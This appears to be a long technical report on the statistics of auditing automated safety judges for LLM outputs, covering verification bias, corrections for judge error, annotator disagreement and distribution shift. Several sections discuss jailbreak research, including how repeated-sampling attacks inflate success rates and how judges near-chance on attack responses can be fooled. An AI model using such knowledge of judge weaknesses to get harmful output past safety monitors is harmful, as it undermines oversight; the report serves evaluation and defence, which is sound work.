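Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published this correction in 1983 for medical studies in which doctors confirm the diagnosis of only some patients. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction uses the proportions among the checked cases to calculate the expected numbers among the unchecked ones. It also works with several tests, so an evaluator with three judges could sample and weight responses by their combination of verdicts.

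The correction is valid only if nothing except the verdict influences which responses humans check. If reviewers pick the passed responses that look suspicious, they will find more misses than a random sample would contain, and the weights will multiply the excess.

### Why flagged responses alone are not enough

The audit that takes the least human work checks only the flagged responses. In the running example, 54 of the 112 flagged responses are unsafe, a precision of 48%. This audit cannot measure sensitivity, because it includes no unsafe responses that the judge missed. Its results would be the same if the judge had missed 600 unsafe responses instead of 6. It also cannot measure the false-flag rate, because it includes no safe responses that the judge passed.

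Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 91% and its specificity is 58%. After weighting the biopsied patients in each group to represent the whole group, the sensitivity is 57% and the specificity is 91%.

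The same mistake is easy to make with language models. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a model that labels job postings as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, so a researcher who read only those postings would have found few errors. But in some groups of postings, up to 26% of those labeled "not remote" were actually remote.

Checking some passed responses solves the problem in principle, but the sensitivity estimate then depends on very few cases. The table shows the possible results of the 288 checks if the judge had missed six unsafe responses.

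| Unsafe responses among the 288 | Probability | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 100% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 89% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 80% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 4% | 73% | 3.7% |

One extra miss changes the estimated sensitivity by about ten points but the estimated unsafe rate by a third of a point. A verdict-based audit therefore estimates the unsafe rate well but sensitivity poorly.

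Cronin and Vickers found similar instability in published work. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the patients whom doctors checked after a negative test had the disease. If one of them had, the estimate would have fallen to 70%. In a simulated screening programme where doctors checked 10% of 5,000 participants, nominal 95% intervals for the test's overall accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

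Even if none of the 288 is unsafe, about 1% of the passed responses (up to 18) could still be, so the sensitivity could be as low as 54/72, or 75%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a more extreme example. If 1% of all items are relevant, and an audit certifies that the relevant items missed by the search make up at most 0.5% of all items, the search may still have missed half of the relevant items.

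Flagged and passed responses also need the same standard of human labelling. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A safety team could cause this by sending flagged responses to specialists and passed ones to crowdworkers, who would miss some of the unsafe responses that the judge missed.

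### How many labels an audit needs

For a proportion *p* and a 95% margin *w*, the standard formula requires

1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*w²*

labels from the relevant class. A random audit has to be larger, because only some of its responses belong to that class.

| Target | Labels in the class | Random labels, 3% unsafe | Random labels, 1% unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-flag rate of 3%, within 1 point | 1,100 safe | 1,150 | 1,130 |
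| False-flag rate of 3%, within 0.5 points | 4,500 safe | 4,600 | 4,500 |
| Sensitivity of 90%, within 10 points | 35 unsafe | 1,200 | 3,500 |
| Sensitivity of 90%, within 6 points | 100 unsafe | 3,300 | 10,000 |

These are averages, so an evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of finding 100 unsafe responses at a 3% unsafe rate needs about 3,900 labels.

The 1,150 random labels that estimate the false-flag rate to within one point also estimate the unsafe rate directly and equally precisely, because both rates happen to be 3%. For a single evaluation, that direct estimate could be enough. Measuring the judge's errors this precisely makes sense mainly if many later evaluations can use the same error rates.

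Finding unsafe responses takes far fewer human labels on attack prompts. In the audit for *SARSteer*, humans labelled 186 of 500 responses unsafe. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 6,200 labels if 3% of responses were unsafe. The audit covered five models, with and without the proposed defence, so its pooled error rates also depend on how many responses came from each combination of model and defence condition.

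### Dividing the labels between safe and unsafe responses

In a fixed-class audit, the evaluator also has to decide how many labels to spend on each class. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that approximately minimises the length of the interval for a fixed total. Restated for safety, it is

safe labels ÷ unsafe labels ≈ [(1 − flag rate)/flag rate] × √(false-flag rate/(1 − sensitivity)).

The first factor gives more labels to the safe class when flags are rare, and the second gives more to the class in which the judge makes more errors. In the running example, the ratio is 16.9 × 0.55, or about 9, so an audit of 400 responses would contain 361 safe ones and 39 unsafe ones.

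The rule uses the flag rate in place of the unsafe rate, which is reasonable when the judge is nearly perfect. Here the flag rate is almost twice the unsafe rate, so the rule asks for too many unsafe responses. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the exact ratio,

(1 − *u*) × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) : *u* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)),

where *u* is the unsafe rate, *f* the false-flag rate and *s* the sensitivity. This is about 18 to 1, or 379 safe and 21 unsafe responses. The difference hardly matters, though.

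| Safe labels | Unsafe labels | 95% margin for the unsafe rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 200 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 361 | 39 | 2.3 |
| 379 | 21 | 2.3 |

The rule needs error rates that the evaluator does not know yet, so Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of, for example, ten responses from each class. They add one error and one correct verdict to each class's counts, so that neither estimated error rate can be zero, and put the resulting estimates into the rule. The final allocation gives each class at least as many labels as it had in the pilot. In their simulations with 200 labels, this method gave shorter intervals than splitting the labels equally between the classes.

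Ten safe responses are too few to estimate a false-flag rate of 3% accurately. About 74% of such pilots would contain no false flag, and the estimate would then be 1/12, or 8%. If the judge also missed one of the ten unsafe responses, the rule would give 31 unsafe labels. The error is harmless here because any number of unsafe labels from 10 to 40 gives a margin of about 2.3 points.

A bigger problem is finding the unsafe responses. A developer who labels responses at random would need about 330 labels to find the ten unsafe ones for the pilot, and about 1,300 to find 39. Taking them only from the responses the judge flagged would make the estimated sensitivity 100%, because the judge caught all of them. The rule is practical when a developer already has human-labelled unsafe responses, perhaps from earlier red-teaming, and has reason to think the judge errs on them at the same rate as on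 the unsafe responses being evaluated.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* leaves this search effort out of its comparison of judge-assisted and purely human evaluation, yet using a judge still usually doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Eight models each judged the other seven models' answers on MMLU-Pro. The corrected estimate needed fewer human labels than a random audit of the same precision in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The judge in the running example would need about 1.4 times as many labels as a random audit, even with the best split and unlimited judge verdicts.

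A verdict-based audit avoids the search because the evaluator already knows which responses the judge flagged. Neyman allocation, the classical rule for dividing labels between the flagged and passed groups, makes each group's share proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels. In the running example, these products are 56 for flagged responses and 106 for passed ones. With 400 labels, the rule would assign 138 to flagged responses, but there are only 112, so the best design labels all of them and 288 passed ones.

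The evaluator has to guess the standard deviations in advance. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) calculates them from the judge's probabilities, so it needs no pilot. But if the judge is confidently wrong, the evaluator could check too few of the responses the judge passed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses a pilot instead and adds half a success and half a failure to each group, so that a group with no observed errors still gets some later labels. The pilot's results influence the later sample sizes, so pooling all the labels as one sample can bias the estimate. The paper avoids this by counting the pilot cases as labeled and using only the later labels to estimate the rest of the group.

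### Combining exact bounds

Projection, the conservative method for audits with few errors, combines exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bounds. Each bound is the lowest or highest rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For example, if an audit finds 9 false flags in 300 responses, the lower bound is the false-flag rate at which 9 or more false flags would occur with a small chosen probability.

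The corrected unsafe rate rises with the flag rate and falls as the sensitivity or the false-flag rate rises. An upper bound on it therefore combines the highest plausible flag rate with the lowest plausible sensitivity and false-flag rate. A 95% bound may be wrong 5% of the time, and the evaluator can split this 5% equally among the three rates, about 1.7% each.

| Rate | Observed | Exact bound |
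| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag rate | 112 of 2,000 | At most 6.8% |
| False-flag rate | 9 of 300 | At least 1.3% |
| Sensitivity | 90 of 100 | At least 81.7% |

The result is

(6.8% − 1.3%)/(81.7% − 1.3%) = 6.8%.

If all three bounds hold, the unsafe rate is no higher than this value. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the three allowances, even if the three samples overlap. DiCiccio and colleagues assume independent samples, which changes the allowances only slightly.

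An unequal split is also valid if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the data, but it helps little here. For example, giving 3.5% to the false-flag rate, 1% to the flag rate and 0.5% to the sensitivity produces a slightly worse bound of 7.0%. If the judge had graded so many responses that the flag rate was effectively known to be 5.6%, the two error rates could each get 2.5%, and the bound would be 5.2%.

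An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can skip auditing the safe responses, because the false-flag rate cannot be below zero. The limit is then the highest plausible flag rate divided by the lowest plausible sensitivity, which gives 8.1% with a 2.5% error allowance for each. Including the 300 safe labels lowers the limit to 6.8%.

All these bounds are conservative because they assume that the audit was unlucky in every respect at once. If an evaluator instead labelled 400 random responses without using the judge and found 12 unsafe, the exact upper bound would be 4.8%. More refined exact methods are less conservative. In the simulations in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence*, most of the usual intervals covered the true value too rarely when the prevalence was 0.4%, while the paper's exact interval kept its coverage without being much longer.

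### An audit of 240 jailbreak responses

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) study how jailbreaks unfold while a model writes its answer. They generated 720 responses to harmful prompts with four open models and three kinds of attack, and used Llama Guard as the main judge. They labelled 240 responses themselves to check Llama Guard and two other judges.

Two authors independently labelled each of the 240 responses as a refusal, as ambiguous or partial compliance, or as harmful compliance. They agreed on 193 (80%) and then settled the other 47 together. The final labels were 74 refusals, 108 ambiguous responses and 58 cases of harmful compliance. On the 132 unambiguous responses, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times, Llama Guard 102 times and the HarmBench classifier 88 times.

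These results do not imply error rates of 22%, 23% and 33% on the full set, because the audit sample was deliberately chosen to include many responses on which the automatic judges disagreed. Whenever two yes-or-no judges disagree, one of them is wrong. On the full set, Llama Guard and GPT-4o disagreed on about 12% of responses. If each was right on half of those and on 95% of the rest, each would be right on about 90% of the full set, but on only about 73% of an audit sample in which half the responses were disagreements.

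Weighting could correct for this if the number of responses drawn from each combination of verdicts were published. An evaluator would also need the errors split into misses and false flags, because many pairs of sensitivity and false-flag rate could produce 102 matches out of 132.

The 108 ambiguous responses are harder to deal with. The unsafe rate is 24% (58 of 240) if partial compliance counts as safe and 69% (166 of 240) if it counts as unsafe. Llama Guard could have classified anywhere from 102 to 210 of the 240 responses correctly, depending on how humans would resolve the ambiguous ones. Leaving them out probably makes the judge look more accurate than it is, since a judge is most likely to err on borderline responses.

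Park and colleagues say that the proportions do not estimate attack success and that borderline compliance is an unsolved source of label ambiguity. Their design is a sensible way to find a judge's weaknesses, but an audit used to correct a rate needs known sampling probabilities and a rule for partial compliance.

### When annotators make mistakes

A reference labelling defines the unsafe rate, so a human label is wrong if it differs from what the full reference procedure would produce. This can happen when the policy calls for three annotators and a settled verdict, but only one annotator does the audit.

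Suppose this annotator misses 5% of unsafe responses and wrongly marks 1% of safe ones as unsafe. In the running example, the annotator would call 3.8% of responses unsafe instead of 3%, and a quarter of those would really be safe. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the annotator's, the judge rarely flags these safe responses, so its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 68%. Its measured false-flag rate barely changes, from 3.0% to 3.1%. With these values, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the annotator's rate of 3.8% rather than the reference rate of 3%. Prediction-powered inference would also estimate the annotator's rate.

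If the evaluator knows the annotator's error rates, the same formula can correct the human labels:

(3.8% − 1%)/(95% − 1%) = 3.0%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes this extension and shows how to recover the judge's own error rates if the judge and the annotator err independently given the true label. That assumption is doubtful because a calm, professional tone can hide harm from both. If the annotator marked no safe responses as unsafe, and the judge missed every unsafe response that the annotator missed, the judge's measured sensitivity would be 95% instead of 90%.

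With several annotators, an evaluator can estimate their error rates without knowing the true labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard latent class model for this in 1979, with a separate sensitivity and false-flag rate for each annotator. The algorithm starts with a guess at each response's label, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each response is unsafe, re-estimates the rates from these probabilities, and repeats until the estimates converge.

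Two annotators are not enough to estimate the error rates without further assumptions. Their labels provide three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns (the unsafe rate and two error rates for each annotator). With three annotators, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns.

If all three annotators have the error rates above, a response that only one marks unsafe has a 0.7% probability of being unsafe, and a response that two mark unsafe has a 93% probability. A majority vote would therefore work nearly as well as the model and would put the unsafe rate at 3.0%. The model is more useful when annotators differ in skill. It assumes that annotators err independently given the true label. The same assumption made judges look too accurate when researchers fitted such models to repeated verdicts, and it would also make annotators look accurate if they all misread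 the policy in the same way.

Labelling every response three times is expensive. When unsafe responses are rare, the evaluator could get a second opinion only on responses that the first annotator marked unsafe, with a third annotator to break ties. For an audit of 1,150 responses, this adds fewer than 60 labels and lowers the expected estimate from 3.8% to 2.9%. The new estimate is slightly below the true rate because nobody rechecks the unsafe responses that the first annotator missed.

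Apparent judge errors are also worth rechecking. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judges on answers that a model should base on supplied sources. Its reference labels recorded only whether each answer repeated one planted false claim. When people reviewed 25 apparent false flags, none was a genuine false alarm. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error in the answer, in two the reference label was wrong, and one was unclear. A safety audit would likewise count correct flags as errors if annotators looked only for weapons advice while the judge also flagged privacy violations.

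However, reviewing only the disagreements biases the results in the judge's favour. Reviewers can correct cases where the annotator's error was counted against the judge, but they never see the responses that both got wrong. A fair review should also include a random sample of agreements.

### When more than one label is defensible

Some disagreements between annotators are not mistakes. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three studies that compared judges with human ratings of software work. In one study, six people rated 400 commit messages (short notes describing a change to code) from 0 to 4 on how well they described what had changed. All six gave the same score for only 8.5% of messages, and their scores differed by at least two points for nearly half.

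He and colleagues compare the judge with a held-out human. They remove one rater, measure that person's agreement with the median of the others, and repeat this for every rater. On each benchmark, the best judge from the original study scored below this human baseline overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not score consistently higher.

Judges sometimes seemed to outperform humans on the most contested items, partly because choosing items on which particular raters disagree lowers those raters' measured agreement. When He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place on contested code summaries, that person also appeared to outperform the other humans. In the 240-response audit, the selection worked against the judges, since many items were chosen because the judges disagreed.

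A safety audit could include a held-out annotator with little extra work if several people already label each response. If one careful annotator differs from the panel on 3% of responses, a judge that differs on 3.2% is about as good as a person by that measure. If annotators differ on only 0.5%, the same judge is much worse than a person.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a forced choice between "safe" and "unsafe" hides whether an annotator considered both answers reasonable. They recommend asking annotators for every label that a reasonable person could give. In an experiment with five commercial models rating toxicity, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels.

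They note that prediction-powered inference has the same problem, because it treats human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own correction, and suggest that where annotators systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements.

To report a rate, the evaluator still has to choose a rule for which responses count as unsafe. Guerdan and colleagues count an item as positive when the share of raters who would choose that label reaches a cut-off, and they treat the cut-off as a policy decision. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 responses in the running example are contested, meaning that both labels are defensible, and 20 of these are unsafe under the reference labelling. The unsafe rate is 3% under that labelling, 2% if only the clearly unsafe responses count, and 4% if all the contested ones count too. Labelling more responses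 would not narrow that range, so an evaluator should publish the rule and the number of contested responses along with the rate.

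## Where exchangeability fails across prompt distributions

An audit measures a judge on a particular set of responses from one model. Evaluators like to reuse audits because human labels are expensive and models, prompts and judges change every few months. But if the new responses come from a different distribution, they are not exchangeable with the audited ones, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds. A corrected rate can then be wrong by more than its interval indicates.

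The damage depends mostly on whether the judge's error rates have changed. Under label shift, only the unsafe rate changes. Safe and unsafe responses each still resemble their counterparts in the audit, so the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate stay the same. Under judge shift, those error rates change, either because someone replaced the judge or because the same judge now grades responses it handles differently.

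### What each estimate assumes

Lee and colleagues list what has to stay the same between audit and evaluation for each method of estimating the true rate. One of these methods, conditional calibration, takes the unsafe shares of flagged and passed responses in the audit and applies them to the corresponding groups in the evaluation.

The methods that use an audit all fit the tuned PPI formula, which is the audit's unsafe share plus λ times the change in the flag rate from audit to evaluation.

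Fiedler shows that setting λ to 1/J turns this formula into the Rogan–Gladen correction. Setting λ to the unsafe share of flagged responses minus the unsafe share of passed responses gives conditional calibration. For the invented judge, that difference is 0.48.

Suppose the original responses have an unsafe rate of 3%, and the evaluator reuses a random audit of those responses to estimate the unsafe rate of new ones. The last two columns give each method's average estimate when the unsafe rate rises to 10%, and when it stays at 3% but the judge's false-flag rate rises from 3% to 5%.

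| Method | What must stay the same | λ | Unsafe rate now 10% | False-flag rate now 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit's human labels alone | Unsafe rate | 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| PPI, tuned | Average of human label − 0.40 × judge's label | 0.40 | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Conditional calibration | Unsafe shares of flagged and passed responses | 0.48 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| PPI, untuned | Judge's average error | 1 | 9.1% | 4.9% |
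| Rogan–Gladen correction | Sensitivity and false-flag rate | 1.15 | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| True unsafe rate | | | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Only the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid under label shift. Each one-point rise in the unsafe rate raises the judge's flag rate by J points, so λ must equal 1/J to recover the whole change. Untuned PPI, which sets λ = 1, misses a share 1 − J of the change, which is only 13% for this judge. Tuned PPI misses 65% because tuning reduces variance by relying more on the audit's own unsafe rate, which is sensible when the audit is a fresh random sample but risky when it is old.

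Lee and colleagues simulated this case by fixing true accuracy at 50% in the evaluation and varying it from 25% to 75% in the audit. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased. With the error rates from their main simulation, untuned PPI would be off by 10 percentage points when the audit's accuracy is 25% or 75%. The simulation holds the judge's error rates fixed, so it doesn't show how often real shifts leave those rates unchanged.

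Judge shift invalidates every method that uses the verdicts, and it reverses their ranking. When the false-flag rate rises to 5%, the judge flags about 151 of 2,000 responses instead of 112. The Rogan–Gladen correction attributes all the extra flags to unsafe responses. With the earlier audit of 300 safe and 100 unsafe responses, it gives 5.2% ± 2.5 points, which just includes the true 3%. With ten times as many graded responses and audit labels, the interval would be 4.4% to 6.0%, which excludes 3%. The shift cannot be detected from the verdicts, because a judge with the old error rates would also flag about 151 responses if 5.2% of them were unsafe.

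Lee and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that evaluators commonly use the same judge and judging prompt on both datasets. This argument is weak because the same judge can have different error rates on different text. They acknowledge this in their limitations, naming response length, style and prompt type as possible causes.

### Other topics, languages and models

As the earlier two-type example showed, a change of topic can cause judge shift even if the judge flags each type of response at the same rate as before. If detailed answers on sensitive subjects, which account for most of the false flags, rise from 20% to 36% of safe responses, the average false-flag rate rises from 3% to 5%. The last column of the table shows the resulting estimates.

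A correction with separate error rates for each topic still works after this change, as long as those rates stay the same. With the audit of 300 safe responses, the corrected estimate would again average 3.0%, but its margin would be about 4 points instead of 2.5.

Exchangeability can also fail across languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, report large, systematic differences in how LLM evaluators score different languages, so one fixed threshold can produce very different acceptance rates. An audit of only English responses therefore gives no good basis for correcting the flag rate in other languages.

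Reusing one model's audit for another can rank the two models wrongly, though it is more tempting because it halves the labelling for a comparison. Suppose a second model has an unsafe rate of 1%, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its safe answers because they are cautious and detailed. The judge then flags 5.9% of all its answers, and correcting that rate with the first model's audit gives 3.3%. The second model would look slightly worse than the first, whose unsafe rate is 3%.

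Fiedler's sign reversal on biology questions was much larger. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge and one shared audit, the corrected difference was −33 points (interval −49 to −19). Even the uncorrected difference of −13 points was closer to the truth. Correcting each model separately gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. Tuned PPI with separate audits got the direction right but overestimated the difference at 15 points (interval 6 to 24).

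Comparing J for the two models is a useful check, but a shared correction can still mislead when the check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A judge can also have the same J on two models but different error rates, because J is only the difference between sensitivity and the false-flag rate.

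### Prompts chosen after seeing results

Developers often build the next test set from the last one's failures. Suppose an evaluator keeps all 112 flagged responses from the running example and a random tenth of the passed ones. About 55 of the 301 responses kept, or 18%, are unsafe. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 39%, because selecting responses by verdict changes the judge's error rates on the set. Conditional calibration gives the correct 18%, because selection was random within both the flagged and passed groups.

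Conditional calibration remains valid only if the evaluator keeps the original responses. If the model answers the chosen prompts again, prompts that led to false flags the first time will probably lead to more, for the same content-related reasons. The unsafe share of flagged responses then also changes, and no method can be safely carried over.

Automated searches for jailbreaks do this on a large scale. Some attacks generate many responses to each request and count a success if the judge flags any of them. If the hypothetical judge made errors independently on each safe response, a model that never responded unsafely would appear to fail 26% of requests after ten attempts and 95% after a hundred. The reported success rate therefore depends on how long the search runs, and an audit of single responses does not give the error rate of the whole search.

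### Near-duplicate prompts and updated judges

Test sets often contain many versions of the same request, which makes the usual interval too narrow even when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose the 2,000 prompts are 200 requests in ten wordings each, and the labels of responses to the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent prompts, so the 2,000 responses give about as much precision as 364 independent ones. Even with human labels on every response, the margin of error for the wider population of prompts rises from 0.75 to 1.75 points.

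If a random split puts some wordings of a request in the calibration set and others in the test set, the measured coverage of a conformal method describes new wordings of the same requests. Coverage on new requests could be lower. The evaluator should keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split and resample whole requests when computing an interval. Fiedler follows the same principle by resampling paired answers together, but does not study dependent prompts. An interval from a random audit of a finished batch remains valid when the batch contains near-duplicates, because the responses to label are chosen at random, but it covers only that batch.

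An updated judge is the easiest change to deal with. An evaluator who has stored the audited responses and their human labels can run the new judge on those responses and estimate its error rates without new human labels. Fiedler notes that this works for both PPI and the Rogan–Gladen correction. PPI also requires the stored responses to come from the model under test. As with any audit, the new judge must not have been tuned on those labels.

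Regrading also shows how much of a change in a score comes from the judge. For example, Anthropic could grade its July responses from Claude Fable 5 with the September grader to see how much of the rise between its two system cards is due to the grader.

### Adversarial prompts

Attack prompts can change the unsafe rate, the style of the answers and the judge's error rates all at once. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the most direct study of this problem, used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to test several kinds of attack on four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B. The attacks included direct requests with repeated sampling, automatic prompt optimisation, and rewriting by a second model. Some used a judge's feedback to choose or improve attempts.

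An automatic judge screened the responses, and humans labelled only those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly above 50%. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified as few as 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. For one judge on Llama's responses, the probability of scoring a harmful response above a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

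Averaging several judges did not solve the problem either. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The study's set of hard cases contains 971 responses on which at most one judge was right.

The screening kept only responses that the first judge flagged, so these accuracies do not describe all responses to attacks. Most attempts fail, often with a plain refusal that any judge can recognise. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses and the first judge flags 500. A second judge that is right on 55% of the flagged responses and 98% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 96%. The design also gives no estimate of sensitivity, because nobody looked for harmful responses that the first judge missed.

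This also makes it hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the attacks. In Gao's test on human-labelled HarmBench completions, the same classifier caught 97% of harmful responses and had a false-flag rate of 16%. Its fall to near-chance accuracy could be due to the new attacks and models, or to the screening, which raised the share of responses that at least one judge had flagged as suspicious. A random sample of all the attack responses would have separated the two explanations.

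Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives both 6,642 and 6,442 as the number of labels, and both four and five as the number of attacks. It reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. These percentages are almost certainly swapped, since the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harm score rises. The average judge accuracy on the full set of requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption.

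If the counts are right, only 22% of the labelled flags were correct, even though the human labels used a broad definition of harm that included partial compliance and instructions that would not work. The 22% is an average over an uneven mix of attacks, so it should not be used to correct the results of any one attack. But it does show that most of an attack's reported successes can be false flags. The study also provides good evidence against checking one judge's flags with another judge, because the four judges performed near chance on that task.

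In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before correcting for the share of flags that were right, and the lowest afterward. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting an attack as successful. If each flag were correct independently with probability 22%, five flags would include at least one truly harmful response 70% of the time. But errors in flags on the same request are probably correlated, so the real figure could be much lower.

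The study also provides a subset of 41 requests on which judges are more accurate, at 70% on average. Restricting a test to these requests changes what it measures, because the unsafe rate then excludes harms that are hard to judge.

### Weighting the old audit

An evaluator can sometimes reweight an old audit to match a new evaluation, giving more weight to the kinds of response that have become more common. This works under covariate shift, where the mix of responses changes but the probability that humans would call a given response unsafe does not. With a fixed reference labelling, this assumption is plausible if the weights are based on the full text of the prompt and response. It is less plausible if they are based on a rough description such as the topic, because drug questions from attackers and from nurses may have very different unsafe rates.

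Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the conformal version in 2019. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how much more common that kind of case is in the new distribution than in the old one. The conformal set for a new case includes a label if

(weight of the new case + total weight of calibration cases with scores at least as high as the label's) ÷ (total weight of all cases, including the new one) > α.

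With equal weights and α = 0.2, the nine calibration cases from the beginning of the report gave a threshold of 0.60. Suppose the three cases with the highest scores (0.30, 0.60 and 0.80) are detailed answers, and detailed answers make up 60% of the new responses instead of a third. Each detailed case then counts three times as much as a plain one. For a plain new response, the total weight is 6 + 9 + 1 = 16. A label with a score of 0.80 passes because (1 + 3)/16 = 0.25, which is above α, while any higher score gives 1/16 and fails. The threshold rises to 0.80, and responses with a probability of being unsafe between 0.20 and 0.80 now get both labels.

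Large weights can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If responses to attacks make up 2% of an audit of 400 responses but half of the evaluation, each of the eight audited attack responses gets a weight of 25. The effective sample size is then about 31 by the usual formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². Weighting cannot correct for an audit that contains no attack responses.

The weights are also hard to estimate from text, because almost any two collections of responses differ in many ways unrelated to the judge's errors. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) therefore converts each input into a small structured description meant to explain the judge's errors, and computes the weights from that description instead of the full text. It reports coverage closer to the target than other calibration methods did when the evaluated model, the way it responds, or the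 topic changed. *Range-GRPO* (2026) later applied the method to reward intervals, to adjust for the changes that training makes in a model's responses.

This seems the right approach, but the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen description. If that description leaves out the feature that makes a new attack confuse the judge, the weights will not correct for that feature. The method also produces intervals for individual scores, so an evaluator would still need another step to bound the unsafe rate.

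For pure label shift, the weights are much simpler. The evaluator estimates the new unsafe rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction and weights each class by its new share divided by its old one. If the rate rises from 3% to 10%, each unsafe case in the audit gets a weight of 3.3 and each safe one 0.93. The twelve unsafe responses in an audit of 400 would carry a tenth of the total weight, so the threshold could depend heavily on a few of them. Label-conditional conformal sets don't require this weighting, because each threshold uses only one class and label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within a class.

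### Group-wise calibration and uncertain weights

Group-wise calibration sets a separate threshold for each topic, language or type of task. It remains valid when the groups' proportions change, because each group's threshold does not depend on the size of the others. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tried this with a judge that rates answers about images on a five-point scale. They sorted 14 datasets into easy, medium and hard groups. Compared with a single calibration, the intervals for easy tasks became 16.6% narrower. On hard tasks, coverage rose from 96.7% to 98.2% and the intervals became 4.1% wider. These gains are modest, since coverage was already well above the 90% target in every group.

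In a safety evaluation, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of groups. Each 95% threshold takes about 630 random labels, so separate thresholds for Anthropic's 16 policy areas in seven languages would take about 70,000. Those thresholds would still not apply to a new kind of attack within a group.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, keep one calibration set and weight it by group. They allow for uncertainty in the group sizes by computing an exact interval for each group's share of the old and new data, then including a label if any weights within those intervals would include it. Coverage is at least

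1 − α − *δ* − *τ* − *κ*,

where *δ* is the chance that the intervals for the group shares are wrong, *τ* measures changes in the mix within groups, and *κ* measures changes in the probability of a label for a given response. The evaluator chooses *δ*, but *τ* and *κ* depend on the new data, and unlabelled responses cannot put an upper limit on them.

The experiments used 336 transfers between tasks, eight open judges, yes-or-no labels for whether an answer was correct, and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88.2% of the true labels on average, and its coverage fell below 90% in 128 transfers. The proposed method covered 96.2% on average and fell below 90% in 48 transfers. But its sets contained an average of 1.87 of the two possible labels, so most contained both and gave no information. A simpler method that weighted the groups by their observed shares, with a slightly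 stricter target, did as well. The extra coverage seems to come mostly from larger sets.

Shihab and Afrin also prove a bound that makes a better method without new labels unlikely. If the probability of a label for a given response can change arbitrarily, then under any method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α, the prediction sets for a yes-or-no label must contain at least 2(1 − α) labels on average, which is 1.8 labels for 90% coverage.

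### Bounding the loss of coverage

Instead of correcting for a shift, an evaluator can try to limit how much coverage it costs. Barber and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind, which Einbinder and colleagues applied to label noise. The evaluator gives each calibration case a fixed weight, chosen without looking at the data, and coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the normalised weight of case *i*. The term *d*ᵢ is the total variation distance between the data in their original order and the data after swapping case *i* with the new case. It is zero when the cases are exchangeable. For independent cases, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

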